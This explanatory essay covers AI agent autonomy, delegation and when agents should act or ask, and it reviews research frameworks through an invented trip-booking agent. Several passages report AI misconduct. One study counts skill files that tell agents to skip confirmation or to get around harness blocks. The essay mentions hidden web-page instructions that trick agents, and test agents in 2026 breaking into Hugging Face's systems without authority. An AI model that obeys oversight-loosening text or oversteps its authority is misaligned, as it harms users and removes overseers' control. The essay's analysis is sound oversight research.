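| 5. Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

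At level 4, a blocker can be a failure the agent can't fix, a missing password, or a consequential action that needs the user's signature. Agents at lower levels also stop for these, but they ask for other kinds of help too. For example, when the imagined agent has to settle the format of its final report, at level 3 it may ask the user what she wants from the report, while at level 4 it chooses a bullet-pointed document and asks her to confirm.

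### Grading the trip agent

Suppose the trip agent searches for flights and compares them without the researcher. It holds a refundable ticket if it thinks that is best and tells her afterwards, but it must ask before buying a non-refundable one. The three schemes then give these grades:

| Scheme | Holding the $700 ticket | Buying the $450 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 7 | Level 5 |
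| Parasuraman and colleagues | All four stages almost fully automatic | Gathering and analysis almost fully automatic; choice and execution need her approval |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 for the agent as a whole | Level 4 for the agent as a whole |

Part of the disagreement is only a difference in numbering. Level 4 out of 5 and level 5 out of 10 both describe the same approval prompt for the $450 ticket, although the first sounds like more autonomy.

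Other disagreements could affect which agent the researcher would want. A second agent might begin by asking whether anything could stop her from travelling, and later ask for approval in the same way as the first. For Feng and colleagues, this makes her a consultant, so the agent drops to level 3. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the purchase stays at level 5 because the scale doesn't account for an early question about her circumstances. That question gives her a good opportunity to mention that her father is ill. She might also think of his illness when she reads "Buy this ticket for $450?", but that prompt is only about the purchase.

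The older scale is more precise about what an agent reports after it acts. Suppose the researcher can no longer intervene in purchases except by switching the agent off. The agent may always report a purchase, report it only when she asks, or decide whether she should know. Sheridan and Verplank place these at levels 7, 8 and 9, while Feng and colleagues would probably treat her as an observer in all three cases. Their scheme also has no obvious level for an agent that acts unless she objects in time.

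Lassiter and Bent set the five user roles beside three other current scales:

- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has four levels: the system only recommends, acts with approval, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without human involvement.
- Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the levels used for self-driving cars, which depend on how many tasks the system can perform and how much it relies on its principal.
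- Morris and colleagues (2023) grade the role of the AI, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent.

The word "consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, but to the user at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale. Calling a product a "level 3 agent" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the scale.

Whether fully autonomous agents exist also depends on the scale used. Lassiter and Bent, citing Jovanović and Campbell (2025), write that none are in operation yet. This is plausible on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where the top level requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight. Level 5, the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, requires much less. A developer could build a Level 5 agent from a weak model by giving users only an activity log and an off switch.

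### Whether autonomy is a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and the environment it works in. In their hypothetical example, a research agent has the same model, tools and computer at all five levels of autonomy, and only how it interacts with the user changes. A capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weaker agent can have a lot of autonomy on a simple, well-defined task.

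This is convincing when the harness enforces the control. If the harness blocks every purchase until the researcher approves it, she keeps that control even after the developer installs a better model.

It is less convincing for an agent that asks for help only when it notices it is stuck. If an airline's website requires a passport number that the agent doesn't have, the agent notices and asks the researcher. But if it misreads "3/4" as March 4, it doesn't notice the mistake and carries on without asking her.

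A better model could change how often this agent contacts her, even if the developer's instruction to ask when stuck stays the same. The agent might find the passport number in an old email and so ask less often. It might also detect that the date is ambiguous and ask about it, which it never did with the old model.

Feng and colleagues could reply that they define autonomy as a property of the design, which has not changed. That saves their claim, but the researcher can then infer less from the level about how much the agent will do without her. They accept that capability can influence autonomy, and they leave open how an agent at level 4 can reliably know when to seek approval. Their claim seems right for controls that depend on something the harness can detect, such as a payment. Where a control depends on the agent's judgement of its own difficulties, developers can't fully determine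 the resulting autonomy through the instruction they choose.

### Autonomy certificates

The same problem affects Feng and colleagues' proposal for autonomy certificates, which builds on their levels. A certificate would be a digital document that gives the maximum level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company, would issue it.

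The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would test the agent privately and either issue the certificate or request a revised submission. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent got a new tool or environment, because either could change when the agent involves its user. For example, the trip agent's certificate would no longer be valid if the agent gained access to email. Renewal might be faster for a minor update.

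Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help evaluators decide what to test. Evaluators might focus on long-term planning for agents at levels 4 and 5, and on how agents decide when to ask for feedback at levels 2 and 3. Certificates could also help developers combine agents that act as one another's users. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for someone to assign work, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

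However, a low autonomy level does not guarantee low risk. Feng and colleagues note that some companies' safety frameworks test whether an AI system can complete a dangerous task alone, such as earning its own revenue. An agent at level 4 might fail that test only because it needs one approval. If a user would readily give that approval, the agent is about as risky as one that needs none.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the required success rate, it is level 5. If it doesn't, the user starts approving and rejecting its actions, as at level 4. The user becomes more involved with each later round until the agent succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level.

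In an invented example, the trip agent has no approval step and a required success rate of 90%. It books 94 of 100 trips correctly by itself, so it is at level 5. The developer then changes only the model, replacing it with a cheaper one. The agent now books only 70 trips correctly by itself and needs a user to reject bad bookings before it reaches 90, so it is at level 4. Its level fell because it became less capable, which is a problem because Feng and colleagues want to keep the test distinct from capability testing. The test works better for an agent with a compulsory approval step, because that agent can't complete a purchase without a user's approval, however good its model is.

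The procedure measures the help an agent needs, but elsewhere in the essay Feng and colleagues say that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent requests. An agent that doesn't notice its mistakes needs help but never requests it. An evaluator could record both how often the agent asked for help and how often it went wrong without asking. Those two numbers would be more informative than a single level.

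### The case against levels

Bradshaw and colleagues think levels of autonomy are a poor basis for designing machines. They draw on a 2012 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The task force recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels. It complained that people often misread Sheridan's scale as assigning one level to a whole vehicle. A mission consists of many functions, some of which run at the same time, and each can have its own division of work between person and computer.

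Similarly, the trip agent may be searching for flights unsupervised while it waits for the researcher to approve a hotel, so no single level of autonomy describes what it is doing.

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that autonomy also depends on the situation. Software can perform very well in the conditions its designers expected and fail badly outside them. A trip-planning agent might be reliable for direct flights but miss that a connection requires a transit visa. The level of autonomy that suits it for one trip could therefore be far too high for the next.

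It is also not always clear which of two arrangements gives an agent more autonomy. Suppose one agent tells the researcher at 3 a.m. that it will buy the $450 ticket in an hour unless she objects. Another agent buys a ticket that she can cancel for free within a day, and tells her at once. The first is at level 6 and the second at level 7, but she has more control over the second.

A defender of levels can reply that a scale should apply to each action rather than to the whole agent. The task force's point about functions supports this, and grading by stage already does it in part. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the trip agent could operate at level 8 when searching, level 7 when holding a refundable ticket and level 5 when buying a non-refundable one. It could answer invitations at level 4, drafting a reply and leaving her to send it. Conditions can account for some changes in the situation.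 Buying could stay at level 5 until her department approves the trip, then move to level 7.

This reply deals well with the complaint about functions. It also suits language-model agents, since a harness can apply a different setting to each kind of tool call. However, someone has to divide the work into actions beforehand, which is difficult for a coding agent that can run any command.

Grading actions one by one can also miss their combined effect. Holding one refundable ticket does little harm, but an agent that holds ten ties up $7,000 on the researcher's card, even though every hold complies with level 7. She would also need a limit on the total. The ranking of levels 6 and 7 is as doubtful for one action as for a whole agent.

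Bradshaw and colleagues also object that in much demanding work, people and machines contribute to the same task so continuously that it makes little sense to speak of handing it over. The reply does not address this objection. The researcher might watch the agent build an itinerary, mention that she would like a free morning, and move a flight herself while it looks for hotels. Feng and colleagues would call her a collaborator, but she and the agent chose the itinerary jointly, and assigning an autonomy level to each action would not show how well they worked together.

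## Delegation and the limits of an agent's authority

The trip agent accepted a dinner invitation, which the researcher had neither authorised nor forbidden. She had given it a question to ask and an email account to use. Delegation means handing a task or decision to an agent while keeping an interest in the result. People rarely spell out everything they are handing over.

### What a person must believe in order to delegate

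Two researchers at Italy's National Research Council worked out a theory of delegation in the 1990s. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), start from planning: a person delegates when she needs or wants someone else's action and makes it part of her own plan. At a minimum, the following must hold:

- She wants a certain result.
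- She believes that the agent is able to bring it about.
- She believes that it will do so in time.
- She prefers to get the result through the agent.
- She has decided to rely on the agent and not do the job herself.

They treat the first four conditions as trust and the last as a separate decision.

Delegation does not require a request. Suppose the researcher's department runs an agent that reserves a block of hotel rooms for every conference its staff attend. She has never instructed it, but she expects a room to be reserved, so she doesn't look for a hotel. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. It exists only in her plans, and the agent may have no information about her.

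Some cases fall in between. If she enters the conference in a shared calendar because she knows the agent reserves rooms for any event listed there, she has influenced the agent without asking it for anything.

Strict delegation rests on an explicit agreement. The agent knows the user is relying on it and commits to the task, and each side knows what the other has accepted. This matters most when something goes wrong. If the hotel cancels its block of rooms, an agent that has agreed to find the user a room should warn her, while the department's agent has nobody in particular to warn.

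Whether a language model can commit itself to anything is debatable, but the harness can supply much of what the researcher needs from a commitment by recording the task, keeping it open until it is done and alerting her if it fails. Without that support, an agent's reply that it will "keep an eye on the fare" may leave her with only weak delegation, because nothing checks the fare after the conversation ends.

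Delegations also differ in how much they specify. "Hold seat 14C on the 9 a.m. flight" is closed, since the agent only has to carry it out. "Get me to the conference" is open, since the agent must find a plan and choose among alternatives. A delegation can also be open about timing, as when a traveler tells the agent to buy "if it looks like the right moment". People often have to delegate openly because they lack the information to be specific, as when a traveler doesn't know which seats are left.

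A person who delegates a task to an agent also has to decide who checks the result. They can check it themselves, leave it to the agent, ask another agent or skip the check. If an agent misreads the date "3/4" when making a booking, and then checks the booking against its own reading of the date, it won't find the mistake.

### Doing less, more or something else

An agent that accepts a task may not do exactly what its principal asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify the possibilities by how the agent's action relates to the request. *Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2023) gives definitions that also cover doing less than the principal asked. Suppose the researcher asks the agent to hold refundable seats on the 9 a.m. flight on 2 April and on a return flight on 6 April.

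| Kind of help | What the trip agent does |
|---|---|
| Literal help: exactly the request | Holds both seats |
| Sub help: only part of the request | Holds the outbound seat, because the return flight has no refundable seats left |
| Over help: the request and more | Holds both seats and reserves a hotel room |
| Critical help: the same result by a different plan | Holds a seat on the 7 a.m. flight out, because the 9 a.m. flight leaves too little time for a connection |
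| Hyper-critical help: a different goal that serves her interests | Holds nothing and asks the organisers whether she can speak by video, because it has found an email about her father's operation that week |

The kinds can combine. An agent that picks the earlier flight and also reserves a hotel gives critical over help.

When an agent cannot fulfill a whole request, doing only part of it, known as sub help, is often the right response, provided the agent reports what is missing. If an agent books only the outbound flight to a conference and reports that it has finished, the traveler may discover at the conference that she has no flight home.

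Falcone and Castelfranchi think a real collaborator must sometimes depart from the request, because the person making it may know less than the agent about what is possible. But they also recognise that the better an agent is at solving problems by itself, the more likely it is to deliver something other than what its principal expected.

When an agent does more than it was asked to do, this will probably cause no real conflict in most cases, since the agent means to help and the principal usually expects some initiative. She may still object if the extra help damages her plans. For example, if the agent books her a hotel room for a conference, she may already have booked one through the conference website, or she may know that the hotel has building work this spring. She may also object because the agent exceeded its role, even if she likes the result. A secretary who signs a letter in her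 employer's name without permission has overstepped, even if the letter is excellent.

Cantucci and colleagues separated these two reactions in an experiment at a Rome museum, where a small humanoid robot offered 84 visitors virtual tours on a computer screen. Each visitor named a favourite artistic period and then took two tours in random order. In the tour with literal help, the robot chose the most important works from that period. In the tour with critical help, it also considered how crowded the simulated rooms were and could include major works from other periods.

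Visitors' average satisfaction with the tour, on a scale from 1 to 5, was higher with critical help (3.52) than with literal help (3.17), but their average satisfaction with the robot's behaviour was lower (3.48 versus 3.82). Cantucci and colleagues had predicted that critical help would score higher on both.

The fall is less surprising given the wording of the question. Visitors rated how satisfied they were with the robot's choice compared with the artistic habits they had expressed, so those who noticed that it had ignored their stated preference had reason to give it a lower rating, even if they enjoyed the paintings. The stakes were also very low, since an unwanted Caravaggio on a tour wastes only a few minutes. People may be less forgiving when an agent chooses a flight they didn't want.

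The results still suggest that a good outcome doesn't fully make up for disregarding a request. An agent can often avoid the problem by proposing the change before making it. The trip agent could point out the short connection and offer the 7 a.m. flight, so that the researcher benefits from what it found and her request still stands. Considering a proposal takes some of her attention, and the next section discusses when that is worthwhile. Giving extra help without asking is easiest to defend when she can undo it for free and nobody else is involved. Booking a refundable hotel room meets both conditions, but messaging the organisers meets neither, because the message might disclose her father's illness to strangers and she could not take it back.

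### Formal and real authority

The researcher may keep the right to decide and still decide very little. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. They were writing about firms, where shareholders nominally control the directors and a board often approves whatever the executives propose. They argue that boards do this because the executives know more.

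In their model, a principal and a subordinate look for a project. The projects all look alike until somebody investigates them, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would pick at random. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. The principal's best project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite, which may be a different project, is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree.

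If the principal has formal authority and is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because she expects αB from it and nothing from refusing. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

If she gives the right to decide to the subordinate, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed, and her choice counts only when he isn't. She can then expect

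e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B.

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives E·e·(1 − α)·B, the value to her of the right to decide, for given levels of effort. The right matters only when both are informed and they disagree.

The right to decide can be worth little, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best ticket is worth $100 to the researcher and the trip agent's favourite is worth $80 to her on average, so α is 0.8. The agent searches thoroughly and is informed 90% of the time, while she glances at the approval prompt and is informed 10% of the time. She can expect $74.80 with the right to decide and $73 without it, so her approval step is worth $1.80. When she has that right, she makes the choice in 10% of cases, the agent effectively makes it in 81%, and neither knows enough to choose in the other 9%. If she studied the flights until she was informed half the time, the right to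 decide would be worth $9, minus the value of her time.

The researcher's approval in the model is sensible, since she has no better information to act on. To decide better, she would need more information rather than a more careful personality. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both shift real authority toward the subordinate. A principal with many subordinates learns less about each proposal, and one who loses money by waiting investigates briefly or not at all. A prompt that reads "this fare expires in ten minutes" therefore transfers real authority to the agent, though the researcher keeps the same formal authority.

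The subordinate in the model also chooses which of his findings to report, as the trip agent does when it draws up a shortlist.

Part of Aghion and Tirole's theory fits software poorly. Their main reason for handing over formal authority is that a subordinate who expects to be overruled will put less effort into finding good projects. A program doesn't search less thoroughly because its user might reject the result, unless a developer has built it that way. The researcher can therefore keep the right to decide without making the agent's search less thorough, though deciding takes her time and causes delay.

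Their account of conflicting interests may also apply to software agents, but something has to cause the conflict. Falcone and Castelfranchi deliberately leave out agents with goals of their own. An agent from a travel company that earns commission on some fares might have a low α by design. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that developers can give an agent an incomplete objective, or the agent can find a loophole in it. The researcher may then get a ticket that is cheap but no use to her.

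Aghion and Tirole also consider a middle ground between keeping and giving up the right to decide, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the principal can pay to reverse the action afterwards. She will do so only when the mistake is worse for her than paying to reverse it. If changing a ticket costs $60, the researcher will keep a flight that is $40 worse than her favourite and reverse one that is $200 worse. She has to accept mistakes smaller than the reversal fee, so an agent that acts first and reports afterwards works best when reversals are cheap.

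### What a delegation should specify

Much of the theory so far concerns what a principal and an agent each know, but two 2026 proposals address what they should write down. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) argue that developers now scatter decisions about an agent's authority across prompts, tool descriptions and software settings, and should set them out in a single policy instead. Their policy has six parts, which cover purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance, and changes over time. In the other proposal, Tomašev and colleagues give more detail on permissions and on agents that delegate to other agents.

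A delegation for the trip that follows these proposals might look like this:

| Part | Terms for the trip agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get her to the conference by the evening of 2 April and home on 6 April, for at most $1,200 |
| When to stop | When a flight and a hotel are booked, after three failed attempts at either, or on 20 March |
| May do alone | Search, read mail about the conference, hold one refundable ticket at a time |
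| May only propose | Anything non-refundable, and any message to another person |
| May never do | Move her other appointments or disclose anything about her family |
| Resources | A payment card with a $1,200 limit, valid until 20 March |
| Information | May use personal details from her mail for this trip, and must delete them afterwards |
| Passing work on | May give a hotel search to another agent, with the dates and a price limit only |
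| Returning control | Sends her a text message, and lets a fare go if she doesn't answer |

These terms would have prevented several of the mistakes in earlier examples. With the date written as 2 April, the harness could have rejected a ticket for March without relying on the agent's reading of "3/4". The agent could not have held ten tickets at once. It would have drafted a reply to the dinner invitation and left her to send it, although she would also have had to approve the harmless question about dates.

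Arora and colleagues want the purpose of a delegated task to include success criteria and explicit conditions for stopping, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts. Their main example is a set of agents that prepares hospital patients for discharge. The agents succeed when every discrepancy in a patient's medication has been resolved or passed to a clinician, the discharge is complete and a clinician has signed off. They must stop if information is missing from the chart for two hours. Arora and colleagues think someone should decide deliberately whether agents keep trying, because agents without a stopping condition can run out of control.

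Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task until somebody can check each piece. This works well for requirements such as "arrives before 6 p.m." and less well for things the researcher cares about but can't easily test. A ticket can pass every check on price, date and refundability but be for a week when she would rather be with her father.

The three rows on what the agent may do follow Arora and colleagues' tiers. In the autonomous tier, the agent acts without review. In the advisory tier, it proposes an action, which a person must approve. In the prohibited tier, it may not act, even if someone tells it to, much as Weld and Etzioni's planner rejects orders that break its absolute conditions. The hospital agents may read a patient's chart and draft discharge instructions, but may never sign a discharge order, change a standing medication order or send instructions to the patient.

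Three tiers are easy to remember, but like Feng and colleagues' levels, they don't distinguish an agent that must report its actions from one that never reports. A policy can cover that difference in its monitoring rules.

Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For serious work, they would grant access only when the agent needs it and only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. They also want permissions to cover particular operations rather than whole tools, so that an agent could, for example, read certain rows of a database but not change them.

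A harness can easily separate reading mail from sending it, but it can't easily distinguish a message that asks about dates from one that accepts an invitation. The table therefore requires approval for every message the agent sends.

Limits on resources also protect against outsiders. Hidden instructions on a web page can trick an agent into misusing its valid credentials, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. A card with a $1,200 limit caps the loss, though it doesn't stop anyone from deceiving the agent.

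Agents need a separate rule for what they remember. After an episode of care, the agents in the hospital example may not keep information that identifies the patient unless someone authorises it. The trip agent has a good reason to use an email about the user's father's operation when it compares tickets, but it shouldn't still remember the email a year later, when it has no reason to.

Arora and colleagues recommend that a team justify using an agent instead of simpler software before anyone writes a policy. The team applies six tests: whether the steps are hard to fix in advance, the task involves messy information, the task requires action in several systems, someone can check progress, the team can limit the harm, and the agent will beat the existing method by a margin stated beforehand. For the hospital, the agent must reduce delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient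 episodes. A hypothetical agent for reviewing code fails four of the tests, so they recommend an ordinary language model for that task.

The paper also lists reasons to reject an agent outright, including irreversible or high-stakes actions. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude the paper's own example, hospital discharge. That example passes because clinicians keep control of the dangerous steps, so the rule makes more sense when applied to each action than to a whole project.

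Writing nine terms for every flight would be unreasonable. Tomašev and colleagues accept that if a task is simple enough, the overhead of delegating it carefully exceeds the task's value, and Arora and colleagues expect low-risk policies to be short. A researcher who travels often could write the terms once and change only the dates and the budget.

There is little evidence for either proposal yet. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and worked through two examples, and they name testing on real systems as the next step. Much of what Tomašev and colleagues describe depends on markets, digital contracts and reputation records that agents would share. A harness can already enforce limits on spending, time and tools without any of these.

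### When an agent delegates to another agent

The trip agent may pass the hotel search to a specialised agent, which may in turn use a third agent to compare prices. Falcone and Castelfranchi pointed out in 1999 that if each agent sees only its part of the plan, and each principal leaves the details to the next agent, the agents can end up carrying out a plan that nobody knows in full.

Tomašev and colleagues would require an agent that delegates part of a task to pass on only the permissions that part needs. For example, an agent booking a hotel would get the dates and a price limit, but no access to the user's mailbox or card. If someone deceives or takes over the hotel agent, the damage is limited to what those permissions allow. They also suggest separate rules about which permissions an agent may grant, since an agent can be good at booking flights but bad at judging other agents.

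Each agent is responsible for the work it delegates. The researcher deals only with the trip agent, so the trip agent must check the hotel agent's work. In a long chain, each agent may carry out a reasonable-looking request without noticing how far it has drifted from what the person at the start wanted. For example, a request for a hotel "somewhere quiet" might become "outside the centre" and then "near the airport".

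To limit this, Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks, fixed points in the delegation chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further along or halt and ask the human principal for fresh authority. A program cannot pay for a ruined trip, so a company or insurer has to back any liability it accepts. If nobody does, only halting protects the principal.

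### How control returns to a person

The terms of a delegation should also cover how it ends when things go badly. Arora and colleagues have the hospital agents refer a conflict to a clinician after a set number of failed attempts, and pass the case, with its context, to the clinician on call if a time limit runs out. Tomašev and colleagues let the system try another agent when a reversible step fails, but require it to stop or bring in a person when the failed step is irreversible and important.

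When an agent hands a task back to a person, the context it gives matters as much as the alert. If the agent writes only "booking failed, please take over", the researcher has to find out whether a seat is still on hold, whether the card has been charged and what the agent has told the hotel. A useful handover lists those facts and the next deadline.

Withdrawing permission does not undo what the agent has already done. The user can cancel the card at any moment, but the $450 ticket the agent bought will still be non-refundable. Tomašev and colleagues also propose revoking permissions automatically, along the whole delegation chain, when monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour, but this can only prevent actions the agent has not yet taken.

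### Instruction files that tell agents not to ask

A principal may set clear terms for an agent and then install a skill that changes them. Skills are reusable packages of instructions for a particular kind of task. Many agents can load them, and people copy them widely. A skill for booking conference travel might include an instruction to complete purchases without confirmation.

In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (October 2026), Sanko and Tian measured how common such lines are. They collected 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They searched the files for phrases related to oversight, labelled 2,097 of the matching passages by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. They counted a passage as loosening oversight if it gives a person less control over the agent, for example by telling the agent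 to act without asking, skip a safety check or carry on when it would otherwise stop, and as tightening oversight if it preserves or adds control.

About 5.8% of the skills contain at least one loosening instruction, and 16.9% contain at least one that tightens. In a test set, the classifier found only 61% of the loosening passages, and 70% of the passages it flagged were actually loosening, so Sanko and Tian think 5.8% is more likely too low than too high. In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally. The rest applied only in particular circumstances, such as automated testing or cases the user had authorised.

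Most instructions that loosen oversight aren't malicious. People usually write them so that a job can run without interruption, which may be sensible in the original project. Trouble can start when someone copies the skill into a setting where mistakes could do more harm. Sanko and Tian found that 93.4% of edited copies left the original's oversight instructions unchanged. Skills that run system commands, install software or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of loosening oversight compared with other skills that had the same amount of oversight language, and they did not compensate by tightening it more.

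The study counts skill files, so it doesn't show how often agents act on them. Many of these skills may be unused, and an agent that loads one may not follow every instruction in it. A harness that blocks payments until the researcher approves them will keep doing so regardless of a skill's text, although some skills instruct agents to get around such blocks. A rule that exists only as text is much weaker, because the agent may follow the skill's text instead.

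The author of a skill is neither the researcher's principal nor her agent, and has no authority over her money. But by installing the skill, she may let that author set the terms of her delegation without having read them. Software that scans skills for security problems gives her limited protection. The better of two scanners that Sanko and Tian tested caught 46% of the loosening instructions, largely because such tools look for attacks rather than for instructions that tell an agent not to ask.

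### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents could reach an outside company's systems, but they had no authority to do so.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's second ground for objecting to an agent's initiative is that the agent exceeded its role. This objection applies here regardless of the agents' goals. Hugging Face had delegated nothing to them, so the limits on their authority had to come from OpenAI.

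In September, OpenAI shelved a new model over concerns that it would not stay within its authorised scope. The decision suggests that OpenAI treated staying within scope as a condition of release, separate from the model's performance.

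## When an agent should act, ask or do nothing

An agent that is allowed to act still has to decide whether it should. The trip agent may have permission to buy a ticket that the researcher turns out not to want. Asking her first would usually prevent it from buying the ticket by mistake, but it would also interrupt her, perhaps about a ticket she was certain to approve.

Two years after Maes and Shneiderman's debate, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) offered a rule for when an agent should act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to combine automation with direct manipulation. He thought agents guessed badly at what people wanted, acted at bad moments and took too little account of the consequences of being wrong.

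### Two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the user wants an action, given what the agent has observed. Acting, asking and doing nothing each have one utility if she wants the action and another if she doesn't. An option's expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by p and 1 − p. The agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

The following invented values for the non-refundable $450 ticket use a scale where doing nothing is worth 0. Asking subtracts 10 whatever she answers, and the agent buys the ticket if she says yes.

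| Option | She wants the ticket | She doesn't want it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 100 | −300 | 400p − 300 |
| Ask first | 90 | −10 | 100p − 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when 100p − 10 is above 0, which means p is above 0.10. Buying is better than asking when 400p − 300 is above 100p − 10, which means p is above about 0.97. So the agent should do nothing when p is below 0.10, ask when p is between 0.10 and about 0.97, and buy when p is higher. If the agent can't ask, it should buy when p is above 0.75.

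If the ticket is refundable and an unwanted purchase lowers utility by only 20, for the trouble of cancelling, the expected utility of buying becomes 120p − 20. This exceeds the expected utility of asking when p is above 0.5. The agent should still ask when p is between 0.10 and 0.5, but it can now buy when it is much less sure that the user wants the ticket.

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, B the benefit of a wanted action, L the loss from an unwanted one and c the burden of asking. The agent should ask rather than do nothing when pB > c, and ask rather than act when (1 − p)L > c. The second condition doesn't include B because a researcher who wants a ticket gets it whether the agent asks first or books it immediately. A very good fare therefore doesn't justify booking without asking, as long as the fare will still be available when she answers.

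The upper threshold, above which the agent should act without asking, is 1 − c/L, where c is the burden of asking the user and L is the loss if the action is wrong. The threshold rises toward 1 as the loss grows. This supports asking before irreversible actions, but the size of the loss matters more than whether the action is reversible. Weld and Etzioni's absolute conditions would block even a $1 booking fee, but under Horvitz's rule an agent shouldn't use 10 units of the user's attention to protect $1.

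A refundable ticket that the user doesn't want still costs her $700 if nobody cancels it in time. An agent that acts on the lower threshold should therefore tell her what it did and keep track of the cancellation deadline.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If the $450 fare expires tonight and she wanted it, doing nothing might be worth −50 to her, and the agent should then start asking once p reaches about 0.07.

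### LookOut

Horvitz used the rule in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar software. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or schedule an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment with its best guess at the date and time. She could correct the guess before saving it.

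The estimate came from a text classifier, which the developers first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut kept learning by recording which messages led its user to open the calendar. It had default utilities for the possible outcomes, and users could change these or set the two thresholds directly.

When LookOut could not work out a day and time, it showed the relevant week or month and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended that agents generally do less when they are unsure, but do it correctly, so that people don't have to undo what the agent did. Similarly, a trip agent unsure which flight a traveler would like could show her the flights for the right day.

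LookOut also tried to offer help at a good moment. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. In one mode, an animated character asked the questions aloud. If the user didn't respond, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, after a wait that depended on LookOut's estimate of how likely she was to want help.

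This was an easy setting for the rule, because the worst result of a wrong guess was an unwanted window on the screen. Horvitz did not compare scheduling meetings with and without LookOut, so the paper shows how to build the rule into a program but not how much it helped users.

### When nobody answers

LookOut's questions could time out, but the rule that chose them did not account for any drawbacks of waiting. Waiting did have drawbacks in the Electric Elves, the system described in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002). The system served a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page.

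The first version learned from examples. Friday asked its user what to do in each situation and whether it should decide such cases alone in future, and it learned rules from the answers. If the rules told it to ask, it waited for a reply indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided by itself. Some of the results were bad:

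- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, also after a time-out.

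A fixed time limit lets the agent do whatever it thinks best if the user doesn't reply in time, no matter how poor its guess is or how much harm a mistake would do.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a strategy, a planned sequence of steps that can pass control between the human and the agent. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent decides if the human hasn't done so within five minutes. A step written D allows more time for the decision by changing the arrangements, for example by moving a meeting back 15 minutes.

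The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the person is likely to answer, how fast the cost of waiting grows, and what it costs to buy time. If someone makes the decision at time t, it is worth Q(t) − W(t), where Q is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control and W is the cost of having waited until then. The expected utility of a strategy with no D step is

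∫ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt,

where P(t) describes how likely the decision is to come at each moment.

Suppose the trip agent is 90% sure that the researcher wants the $450 ticket and has already asked her. Her own decision is worth 90 on average, since she will take the ticket if she wants it and decline otherwise. The agent's best choice without her answer is to buy, which is worth 60, so her answer adds 30. If she has a 25% chance of answering in any given hour, the expected wait is four hours. If waiting loses 5 an hour, the expected loss is 20, so the agent should wait. The calculation is the same after each hour without an answer, so the agent should keep waiting however long she has been silent. If the loss rises to 10 an hour in the evening, the expected loss from waiting becomes 40, and the agent should then buy the ticket without her answer.

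Scerri and colleagues show that, in general, an agent should take a decision back from a person once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own. If that loss doesn't accelerate and the person's chance of replying stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely.

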